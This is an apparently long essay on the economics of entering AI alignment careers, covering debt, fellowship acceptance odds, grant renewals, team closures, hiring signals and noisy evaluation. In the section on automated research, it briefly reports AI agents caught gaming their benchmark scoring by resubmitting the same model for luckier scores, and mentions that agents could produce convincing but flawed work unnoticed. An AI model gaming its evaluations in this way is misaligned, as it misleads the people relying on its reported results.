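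Debt may affect which job graduates choose because those who have already borrowed $20,000 can't borrow as much when they want a car or a home, as Rothstein explained in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A focus on schools*. They may need a good salary straight away, even if they would be comfortable later in either job. Economists would not have expected much of an effect, because a person who can borrow freely against future earnings shouldn't change occupation over a debt of that size. Spread over a forty-year career, it comes to $500 a year, ignoring interest, which is less than half a per cent of the hypothetical engineer's $120,000 salary.

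Another explanation is that some people dislike owing money. Rothstein and Rouse looked for evidence in graduates' donations to the university. Graduates with more debt gave less and were more likely to break a pledge made in their final year. Someone who breaks such a recent pledge has probably run short of cash. Rothstein and Rouse consider limited access to credit the more likely explanation, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

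If that is right, the timing of pay matters as well as the amount. Debt is more likely to deter people from the year or so before their first secure post, when they are living on a stipend and then perhaps on nothing. Loan payments in those months make the risk less attractive, as rent and childcare did for the cautious engineer. Debt may do little to deter people from the occupation itself, since an established alignment researcher can earn far more than a teacher or a charity worker. However, the study covers a single elite university, and students elsewhere may have more debt and fewer well-paid offers.

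### Family money

Wealth should have the opposite effect to debt, and it seems to when people decide whether to start a business. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work by Schmalz, Sraer and Thesmar, in which a 36 per cent rise in house prices increased the chance of starting a business by 24 per cent. A homeowner whose house has gained value can borrow more against it, and may worry less about failing. Either would make it easier to take a risk, but someone who lacks capital needs a loan, while someone who fears failure may need only a promise of support if things go wrong.

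The evidence on family background in research careers is descriptive. *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (Morgan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities. The professors were up to 25 times more likely than the general population to have a parent with a doctorate, and the rate was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities.

The survey shows that entry to a long and uncertain research career is very unequal, but not how much of this is due to family money. Money is one plausible reason, since a parent with a doctorate may pay the rent during a bad year. But that parent may also explain how to choose a supervisor, or make a life of short contracts seem normal, and children of academics may simply like academic work more.

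### How large the effects are

Few people start businesses, so even a large relative increase can mean only a small number of new entrepreneurs. The Canadian reform produced about one additional entrepreneur for every 53 mothers who became eligible for longer leave. The other 52 would have made the same choice about starting a business without it, although they may have valued the leave for other reasons. A scheme that protected every engineer's job to move a few of them into alignment would likewise mostly protect people who would never move or would have moved anyway.

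Because alignment is a small field, even a weak response among engineers could matter a great deal to the organisations hiring them. If 50,000 engineers had some interest in alignment and a right to return led 1.9 per cent of them to join the field, that would be 950 people, a little below McAleese's estimate for the whole field in 2025. This calculation only illustrates scale, since there is no good reason to expect the same percentage and the field could not absorb 950 newcomers at once.

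Factors other than risk can change people's choices by similar amounts. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a study by Lerner and Malmendier that compared Harvard Business School class sections with different numbers of former entrepreneurs. When the share of former entrepreneurs in a section fell from 7.7 to 4.8 per cent, the share of their classmates who went on to start businesses rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. That is a relative rise of about a third, even though nobody had more money or a safer job to go back to. The former entrepreneurs may have talked classmates out of bad ideas.

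### Attitudes to risk

One might expect people who mind risk less to fill the insecure occupations. Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting*, using a large German household survey that in 2004 asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Answers to this question had predicted how people chose between lotteries for real money. The main analysis covered about 3,600 men aged 25 to 55 who were full-time employees.

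The researchers predicted each man's pay from his schooling, experience, time with his employer and occupation. They measured an occupation's risk by how widely actual pay varied around these predictions. Someone entering an occupation faces more uncertainty if people with the same training can end up on very different salaries. The measure ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across occupations, with an average of 0.4.

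Men who were more willing to take risks tended to work in riskier occupations. In occupations where average willingness to take risks was one point higher, the measure of earnings risk was higher by about 0.05, or an eighth of its average level. Men who rated themselves one point higher also earned about 1.2 per cent more than similar men in the same broad occupation. These are correlations, and working in a risky occupation might make people describe themselves as bolder. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the link should then have been strongest among the men who had worked longest, and it wasn't significant in that group.

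The link was also weak and not statistically significant among the men with the least experience, and strongest in the middle of working life. Bonin and colleagues suggest that people need time to learn about their talents and the labour market before they settle in an occupation that suits their taste for risk. The value of trying out different jobs early on may also weaken the link. The least experienced group included men with up to 15 years of potential experience, so it would cover most applicants for alignment fellowships and many of the people who supervise fellows.

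Within the public sector, attitude to risk did not predict who worked in the riskier occupations, perhaps because pay there varies little. The link between attitude to risk and occupation was generally weaker among women than among men, and among women it disappeared when the researchers compared average attitudes across broad occupational groups.

The German measure also omits much of the risk of an alignment career. It measures how widely pay varies among people with full-time jobs in an occupation, so it excludes those who tried to enter and failed. A field in which everyone with a job earned about the same would look safe, even if most applicants were never hired.

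## How insecure alignment careers are

Most people who apply to work in alignment never get in. Those who do can still lose their positions when a grant runs out, an employer closes their team, or AI systems become able to do their work. Some of these setbacks are much worse than others. A rejected applicant has spent a few evenings applying, while someone whose last grant ends after three years may find that former colleagues have been promoted twice.

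### Getting in

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3 per cent of those who sent in the initial form and about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7 per cent) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* MATS had reorganised its selection by then, so the rise from 4.3 per cent doesn't show that getting in had become easier. The number of completed applications had nearly doubled in four rounds, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

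MATS made offers to 6.4 per cent of applicants who chose its empirical track and 3.8 per cent of those who chose policy and strategy, though many chose more than one track. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and Pivotal puts its rate at around 3 per cent. SPAR accepted about 18 per cent in autumn 2025.

These rates make entry look harder than it is for a strong applicant who tries several programmes. Someone with a 4 per cent chance at each of five fellowships would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent, but organisers look for similar things, so some people get several offers and many get none. The student who spent sixty hours on seven applications got three offers. Rejection is also seldom final. MATS encourages people to reapply, and its own analysis (MATS, 2026) found that returning applicants did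 better than new ones, mostly because more of them got through the early stages.

Application time varies by programme. For its winter 2027 round, MATS asked for two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, which it expected to take a few hours together. Applicants who reached the empirical work test had three to five more hours of coding, and mentors could add interviews and tasks. Pivotal has cut its main form to under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. MATS applications closed on 6 September 2026 for a programme that starts on 19 January 2027, and applicants had to make plans for about two months without knowing whether they would get an offer.

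### Is it worth applying?

Pivotal shortened the form partly because of a calculator it had published to help people decide whether to apply. The calculator treats an application as a bet:

value of applying = P × (F + I − C) + V − T.

P is the chance of acceptance, which Pivotal estimated at 3.5 per cent for an average applicant. F is the stipend and benefits, I is what the applicant would pay for the contacts, the training and the good they would do, and C is what they would otherwise have earned during the programme. V is the value of what the applicant learns by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and T is the value of the time the application takes.

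Pivotal gives two fictional examples, an undergraduate with part-time work and a professional with a good job. The table applies the 3.5 per cent rate to both.

| | Undergraduate | Professional, ordinary place | Professional, senior place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend and benefits (F) | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
| Intangible value (I) | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up (C) | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
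| Cost of applying (T) | £80 | £180 | £180 |
| Value of applying at 3.5 per cent | £368 | −£118 | −£48 |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.6 per cent | 11.3 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

Applying is worthwhile for the undergraduate even with very poor odds, but the professional needs better odds than average. Pivotal's example assumes a 10 per cent chance, which makes it worthwhile for the professional to apply for a senior place but not quite for an ordinary one. If the application took two hours instead of three, the ordinary place would be worth applying for too.

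Acceptance rates are a poor guide to any one person's chance, as Pivotal warns. If a few outstanding applicants have a good chance and everyone else has almost none, hardly anyone's chance is close to 3.5 per cent. The model also understates the downside of applying for people who already apply for as many posts as they can manage, since each application replaces another that might have had better odds.

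A more serious omission is what happens after the nine weeks. Pivotal leaves out risk aversion because an application puts only about three hours at stake, which is reasonable for the decision to apply. But people who have to resign from good jobs to take part risk much more, and the difficulty of returning to work afterwards matters more to them than the difficulty of getting in. Suppose the professional has an even chance of finding no post afterwards and losing £8,000 in pay before returning to ordinary work. The expected loss of £4,000 exceeds the £3,500 that the senior place was worth, so applying wouldn't be worthwhile even if acceptance were certain.

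### Grants that run out

The odds improve once people are admitted to a fellowship. MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for one. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months, and it funded 70 per cent of applicants in one cohort and about 90 per cent in a later one. Fellows whose projects went badly may not have applied, so a typical fellow's chance of getting an extension is probably lower.

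Even good odds are a problem if people must face them often. Someone who lives on six-month grants for three years needs five renewals. With an 80 per cent chance each time, the chance of getting all five is

0.8^5 ≈ 33 per cent.

One-year grants would require only two renewals and raise the chance to 64 per cent. The calculation is simplified, because a researcher with good results should find each renewal easier, and many people move to a salaried post before the three years end. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, which would be unlikely if most of them had depended on many short grants in a row.

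Alignment researchers with good results can still lose their funding if the funder runs out of money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became one of the largest donors to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money already paid to some recipients.

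Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the field's largest charitable donor, and it mostly gives away the fortune of one couple. In a report on MATS, Filan listed it first among the 2024 donors "without whom MATS would not be possible", followed by the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list doesn't show how much each gave, but it suggests that a change of mind at one foundation could affect both the fellowships and the grants that people hope to get afterwards. Researchers would then lose their funding at the same time and compete for what remained. Someone deciding whether to enter the field can't reduce this risk by applying to more programmes if the same donor pays for them.

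Anthropic's planned share listing could bring in new donors, because staff and founders who care about AI safety could more easily sell shares and donate the money. That would make the field depend less on one foundation but more on the price of AI shares, which fell sharply in autumn 2026. It would also increase career risk in one respect, because a fall in share prices that reduces donations may also lead technology companies to hire fewer people. A researcher whose grant isn't renewed would then have more trouble finding work outside the field.

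### Teams that close

A job at a large AI company avoids the problem of short grants, but the work may end before the job does. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In February 2026, it disbanded its mission alignment team, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. That team existed to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that its seven members moved to other teams.

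OpenAI merged safety with research in July as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that senior researchers in cybersecurity, biology and other areas all report to the new head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that these subjects now have separate leaders within existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

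These reorganisations therefore pose little career risk, but they can still take away the reason someone took the job. The cautious engineer in the earlier example would enter alignment only if the work was worth at least $20,500 a year to them beyond its pay. If a reorganisation moved that engineer to ordinary product work, they would keep the salary but lose the extra value. People who can't be sure of staying in alignment work have reason to give that value less weight when deciding whether to enter the field.

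Safety researchers may also clash with their employer more often than other engineers do, because part of their job is to find faults in its products. OpenAI dismissed three of them around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports that the researchers dispute the dismissals and argue that the firings will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Three dismissals at one company are too few to show how common such cases are, and someone with experience at OpenAI will probably find other work.

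People at universities and public bodies can be in a weaker position. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where several early researchers on AI risk worked, closed in April 2024. The faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute had a famous university's name and willing donors, so it would have looked like a safe employer to most applicants.

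The director of the US government's centre for testing new AI models stepped down in July 2026 after only three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Staff there still have jobs, but researchers who can't publish have less to show their next employer. Google's decision to move a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs raised similar concerns about what the team would still be able to do (Blueprint for Free Speech, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*).

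### Work that AI systems take over

Even a researcher with a permanent post and a secure employer could find that AI systems do the same work for less money. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how close this is by setting AI agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong). Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and fellowships train people to do the kind of research that this work helped to automate.

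Five agents worked on each fault at once. An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured the model on three to five public tests, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

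A model that went from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, they asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (two and a half years on average), had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results.

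The researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200. Running five agents for 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost about $128, not counting the computers they used to train the models. An employer trying to fix a fault it can measure now has good reason to try agents before hiring another junior researcher.

The agents had an important advantage in the comparison. They tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers got a single attempt and couldn't see how their idea performed. The best of so many results will owe something to luck, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find. The agents also needed monitoring for cheating, which was caught in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier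 score.

Another experiment was closer to what companies do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't measure alignment overall.

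Much alignment research has no test that a program can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that many important tasks are vague and hard to check, so AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Companies would then believe they had solved a problem when they hadn't. If this is right, people who can judge whether an argument about safety holds will be needed for longer than people who improve scores on known tests. But a company that doesn't notice the errors may not hire the people who could catch them.

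### Choosing a five-year doctorate

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will look for a job in 2032. Suppose the doctorate costs $75,000 a year in lost pay, or $375,000 in total, and then raises the graduate's pay by $30,000 a year for 25 years. Before interest, the graduate earns an extra $750,000, twice the pay lost.

Now suppose that each year, from the start of the doctorate, there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems take over the work that earns the extra $30,000. The student can expect only about five and a half years of extra pay, worth $164,000, and loses more than half of the investment. With these figures, the student can expect to lose money on the doctorate once the yearly risk exceeds about 4 per cent. A nine-week fellowship is much less exposed to this risk, because it costs less and the person starts to benefit sooner.

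A doctorate can still make sense for some people. Students can limit the loss by changing topic or leaving early, and some want the degree for its own sake. AI may also take over much ordinary programming, which would make the salary a student gives up less secure than the calculation assumes. A doctorate may still be the best training for work that agents do badly, such as deciding what to measure. The choice of topic and supervisor probably matters more than it used to. A student who spends five years improving results on public tests is taking a bigger risk than one who learns to design tests or find flaws in other people's arguments.

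### Pay and the way back

There is a good case that this insecurity does engineers little harm. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety research as very competitive to enter but well paid for those who get in, with many backup options. It says that even nonprofits pay competitive wages to attract good people. It gives an old median salary of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, and thinks that AI jobs often pay more.

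Newer figures for fellowships support the same conclusion. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a four-month programme that pays about $67,000, equivalent to $200,000 a year. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The hypothetical engineer with a safe job at $120,000 would earn more during this trial than by staying in that job. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is $19,200, with free housing and food, which is a pay cut for most experienced engineers but a good income for a student.

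An engineer who spends a year training models and running experiments on them is doing work that technology companies also hire for, so the return penalty may be close to zero. It may even be negative if the engineer gained machine learning experience that an earlier job didn't provide. In the earlier example, a one-year trial stopped being worthwhile once the penalty passed about $7,600 a year, and many engineers could probably stay below that. But nobody seems to have measured what people earn after leaving alignment, and an employer may still ask why the attempt ended.

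80,000 Hours notes that there are fewer theoretical posts than empirical ones, that most of the theoretical posts for contributors are probably in academia, and that academia generally pays less. A mathematician who leaves after three years can still apply to banks or software companies, but three years of proofs about hypothetical AI systems will help less than three years of programming would have.

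Governance researchers are also paid less. GovAI, a research organisation, runs a fellowship in Washington that is open to both newcomers and experienced professionals (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026*). It paid $21,000 for three months, less than half the weekly rate at Anthropic, according to AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. Żurek points out that policy jobs often require living in a particular city, such as Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. A lawyer can go back to practising law, but someone whose only experience is in AI policy depends on a few employers.

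Because of immigration rules, a short gap between posts can end a foreign researcher's attempt to enter the field. GovAI's fellowship was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States. MATS pays for a J-1 visa, which admits people for a particular exchange programme, but J-1 holders normally have to leave within 30 days of finishing. A Brazilian engineer whose fellowship leads to no offer therefore has a month to find a post and an employer willing to sponsor another visa, while an American with the same skills and savings can spend six months looking for work nearby.

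## Why ability and achievement in alignment are hard to read

How easily someone can return to ordinary work after a few years in alignment depends partly on how employers judge those years. Suppose a researcher could spend next year on a theory problem, such as how an AI system should reason about copies of itself, and publish the answer as a long post on a forum for alignment researchers. Or she could improve a known method for detecting unsafe outputs and publish a paper at a large machine learning conference. Both take equal skill, and the post may well be more useful. But the paper will probably help her more if she later applies to a bank or a university, because the people reading her application know the conference and can't judge the post.

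Outsiders may be unable to judge alignment work, alignment organisations may be unable to judge experience gained elsewhere, and applicants may be unable to tell what either group is looking for.

### How employers infer ability

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, so the offer depends on visible facts such as education and past jobs. A cautious employer offers less than the applicant's expected productivity is worth, just as the cautious engineer valued the move into alignment at less than its average outcome. If an employer expects two applicants to be equally productive, the one who is harder to judge may therefore get a lower offer.

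Applicants can try to stand out by acquiring a signal, which is Spence's term for a visible fact that a person can change, such as a degree. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less. Suppose a strong researcher is worth $200,000 to an employer and a weak one $100,000, and that the employer can only count papers. Each paper costs the strong researcher $25,000 in time and effort and the weak one $50,000. If the employer pays $200,000 to anyone with at least n papers and $100,000 to everyone else, the weak researcher won't bother to write them when

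$200,000 − $50,000 × n < $100,000, so n > 2,

and the strong researcher will write them when

$200,000 − $25,000 × n > $100,000, so n < 4.

Requiring three papers therefore separates the two. The proportions are Spence's, with papers in place of education. A forum post fails as a signal to outsiders because a bad one takes only an afternoon to write, and they can't tell it from a good one.

Signals can also be wasteful. After paying for three papers, the strong researcher is left with $125,000. If half of all researchers were strong and the employer couldn't tell which, everyone would get $150,000. Spence's model assumes that the signal has no value of its own, which understates the value of research papers, but it shows why people may write papers that nobody needs.

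Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied career concerns, meaning the effect of people's hopes for future jobs on what they do now. In his model, neither the employer nor the worker knows at first how able the worker is. A year's output depends on ability, effort and luck. Employers use it to revise their estimate of the worker's ability, and next year's pay follows the estimate:

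change in estimate = V(ability) / [V(ability) + V(noise)] × surprise.

V(ability) is the variance in ability among people who look alike to employers, V(noise) is the variance due to luck and misjudgement, and the surprise is how much better the work looked than expected.

Suppose the standard deviation of ability is worth $20,000 a year, and employers misjudge conference papers by about the same amount and forum posts by three times as much. If the researcher's work looks $20,000 better than they expected, her pay next year rises by $10,000 for the paper but only $2,000 for the post. Next year's pay therefore gives her five times as much reason to put effort into the paper. Holmstrom's general result is that reputation motivates people better when others can observe their output accurately. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the mathematics in this part of Holmstrom's paper in *Corrigendum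 to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

Work that is hard to judge can appeal to cautious people. Holmstrom pointed out that they dislike projects that will clearly reveal how good they are, and prefer ones whose failure they can blame on something else. Researchers who fail at a theory problem that may have no solution can blame the problem.

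But the problem is worse if the researcher can't show others how promising the project was. Employers who see only that it failed will assume it was about as promising as a typical project worth trying, so they judge someone who took a long shot too harshly. People then avoid long shots, employers come to expect safer projects, and failure looks even worse. In Holmstrom's example, this continues until nobody proposes anything. He gave reasons why this may not go that far in real workplaces. For instance, some people know they are better than employers think and will take risks to prove it.

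### Alignment work that outsiders can't judge

Some outsiders lacked both the knowledge and the will to judge alignment work. Until recently, most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Academics have become more interested as powerful AI has seemed more likely, so a theorist who leaves the field now should have less to explain than one who left in 2015.

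Formal publication doesn't always make a researcher's ability easier to judge. LawrenceC (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, recounts that the preprint server arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, later highlighted an updated version. Three reviewers gave another alignment paper scores of 3, 5 and 9. LawrenceC says reviewing is inconsistent throughout machine learning, and knows of several papers that one conference rejected and the next selected for a talk. Outsiders can judge a conference paper more easily than a forum post, but a year of good work may not produce one. Empirical researchers can at least fall back on programming skills, which any technology company can assess.

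### Outside experience that the field can't judge

A 2026 study drew on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals making serious efforts to join AI safety and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and operations. Thirteen people called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever attempted.

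Organisations had plenty of applicants to choose from. One received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reviewers reportedly spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each applicant, so sifting 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. They were behaving like Spence's cautious employer, who will not pay much for a worker whose ability is uncertain.

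Organisations also took up a lot of applicants' time trying to reduce that risk. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the applicant would have expected for a higher post in another industry. Another applicant completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

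Three organisations said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five of the interviewees who worked on hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which fellowships or other programmes they had taken part in, and whether they used the right vocabulary. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning to assess skills such as operations or communications. One candidate with about fifteen years of experience in digital products found that organisations couldn't think of a way to use those skills.

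Mistaken beliefs about outsiders can last a long time. In a reply to the study, someone with more than 20 years in public health recalled hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Spence noted that if a group stops applying for a type of job, employers never get the evidence that would correct their view of that group. An organisation that discourages former officials from applying won't find out whether they would have done well.

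Long tests have a reasonable defence, though. One organisation found that people with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs, and AI now makes it easy to tailor a CV to a job advertisement. If CVs mislead this often, it is worth some trouble to watch people work, though this doesn't require an eight-month process.

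The study probably overstates how common these difficulties are. The interviewers found most of the 18 professionals through the response to their earlier article about hiring in the field, and people who had moved easily had less reason to get in touch. They also didn't separate people who had already found work from those still looking. Few of the 18 seem to have been scientists, and the field can judge a machine learning engineer's experience more easily, so the findings apply more to operations, policy and communications than to alignment research.

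One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme. Graduates of any subject took one national assessment of general skills such as writing and analysis. Those who passed could apply to every federal agency, and those hired got two paid years in which they and the agency could judge the fit. A shared test for alignment would spare applicants from proving the same skill to five organisations. But alignment organisations are separate employers, unlike federal agencies, so they would first have to agree on what to test.

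### Applicants who don't know what counts

Nine candidates in the interview study did not know which signals mattered. One, with ten years of product experience, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count or who would value it. Another described the same career differently to different organisations, depending on whether they seemed to care more about commitment to alignment or about competence. Recruiters could be unsure too. One had to screen people for taste, judgement and a unique online presence without any shared definition of them.

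Fellowship applicants have a similar problem because mentors want different things. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one part of the summer 2024 application, in which ten of 18 mentors set their own questions, some requiring several hundred words. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant got into one of nine MATS streams in 2026 after being rejected by the other eight, as well as by Astra and OpenAI's fellowship. The applicant had done research in mathematics and automated planning, and suspected that having a well-known co-author on a published mathematics paper had helped. Someone with a similar background who had applied only to the other eight streams might have concluded that the field had no use for mathematicians.

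Many rejection letters don't explain what went wrong. A rejected applicant who collected letters from 20 organisations found that almost all advised people to apply again and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, which most applicants to selective fellowships have probably heard of. A few letters said hardly anything. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, did much better. It has seven versions of its letter for different situations, including one for overqualified applicants who may want to teach instead. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and someone who reached the third round got long comments on a work test, many of them generated by AI.

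Feedback takes time. Ten minutes for each of the roughly 2,100 people MATS turned down in summer 2026 would come to about 350 hours. Some organisations also worry that a careless sentence could lead to a legal claim. It would make sense to give general advice to those rejected early and personal comments to those who have spent a day or more on tests. Seven people in the interview study considered feedback one of the field's best opportunities to improve. Seven had also reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, though money was part of the reason for some.

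Applicants also rarely give organisations feedback. One interviewee kept quiet about a bad application process because the organisation might later act as a reference.

### How well insiders judge

All this would matter less if alignment organisations reliably recognised good researchers once they had met them. An anonymous senior researcher tested this informally and sent the results to LawrenceC. The researcher listed 60 people they had first met before 2021, all of them junior and already interested in AI safety at the time, then guessed how promising each had seemed at that meeting, on a ten-point scale, and rated how promising they seemed now.

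The ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

With this much noise, a high cutoff can exclude many people who would later be rated highly. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 7 per cent of people first rated 6 would later reach 8, compared with 23 per cent of those first rated 7. A fellowship would be right to prefer the 7s, but if four applicants were rated 6 for every one rated 7, accepting only the 7s would mean turning away more future 8s than it accepted.

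This is one person's exercise, and the first ratings were guesses made years afterwards. Knowing how people had turned out probably pulled those guesses towards the later ratings, so the real first impressions were probably even less accurate. The later ratings also partly reflect who got hired, so they are not an independent measure of ability. Still, Żurek's review similarly concluded that, in hiring generally, even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

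*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence, on judgements of research proposals rather than of people. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, in groups of three that answered the same question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

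Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. After discussion, agreement reached 68 per cent for judgements a researcher felt strongly confident about, but these made up fewer than one in five comparisons. Agreement in every other group was between 42 and 59 per cent. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

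To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Human agreement was an estimated 77 per cent on the resulting 92 pairs, and 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. These figures, which describe the clearest cases, suggest that experienced researchers can often tell a very good proposal from a poor one, but that their choices between proposals of similar quality are close to chance.

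The proposals all came from one model, so they may have been more alike than proposals from people would be. A mentor choosing a fellow can also look at past work and set a test. But a popular programme has to choose between many applicants who look about equally good, which puts its mentors in much the same position as the ten researchers. The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, and the others did about as well as chance, so handing the decision to a model would not have helped.

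Noisy selection limits how useful feedback can be. If another mentor could easily have accepted a rejected applicant, a letter listing the applicant's weaknesses may lead them to fix something that didn't matter. Telling them they came close would be more accurate.

LawrenceC knew a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme rejected them, and argues that most people take rejection too seriously. The organiser of a 2015 workshop told LawrenceC that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute, but LawrenceC later joined a leading alignment organisation. An AI company chose not to extend Beth Barnes's fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job instead, and she went on to lead METR. Both stayed and did well. Others who stayed after similar setbacks may not have succeeded, but nobody has collected their stories.

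### When AI can write the paper

AI is making publication counts less useful to employers who might prefer them to experts' noisy judgements. In the earlier example, asking for three papers worked because a paper cost the weak researcher twice as much as the strong one. If AI brings the cost down to $10,000 for both, any number of papers worth writing for the strong researcher is also worth writing for the weak one. If AI instead cuts both costs by 90%, a paper still costs the weak researcher twice as much, so the employer can still tell them apart but must ask for more than 20 papers.

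STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. Much of theoretical alignment research also consists of proofs, so it may face the same problem. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. Submissions to ICLR, which publishes a good deal of empirical alignment research, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

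STOC now requires authors to put their names on their submissions and make the submissions public. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantial use. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In Spence's terms, the talk is a better signal than the paper because explaining a proof is easier for someone who understands it. But an author could still rehearse an explanation written by AI, and nobody asks questions during a recording.

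Hiring committees are looking for other ways to judge people. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes young researchers who wonder whether to join a gold rush of AI-written proofs and can't tell how a committee would value such proofs. Huiberts recommends a practice already common in Europe, where applicants choose three papers and the committee judges those instead of counting the rest. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on worked this way, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

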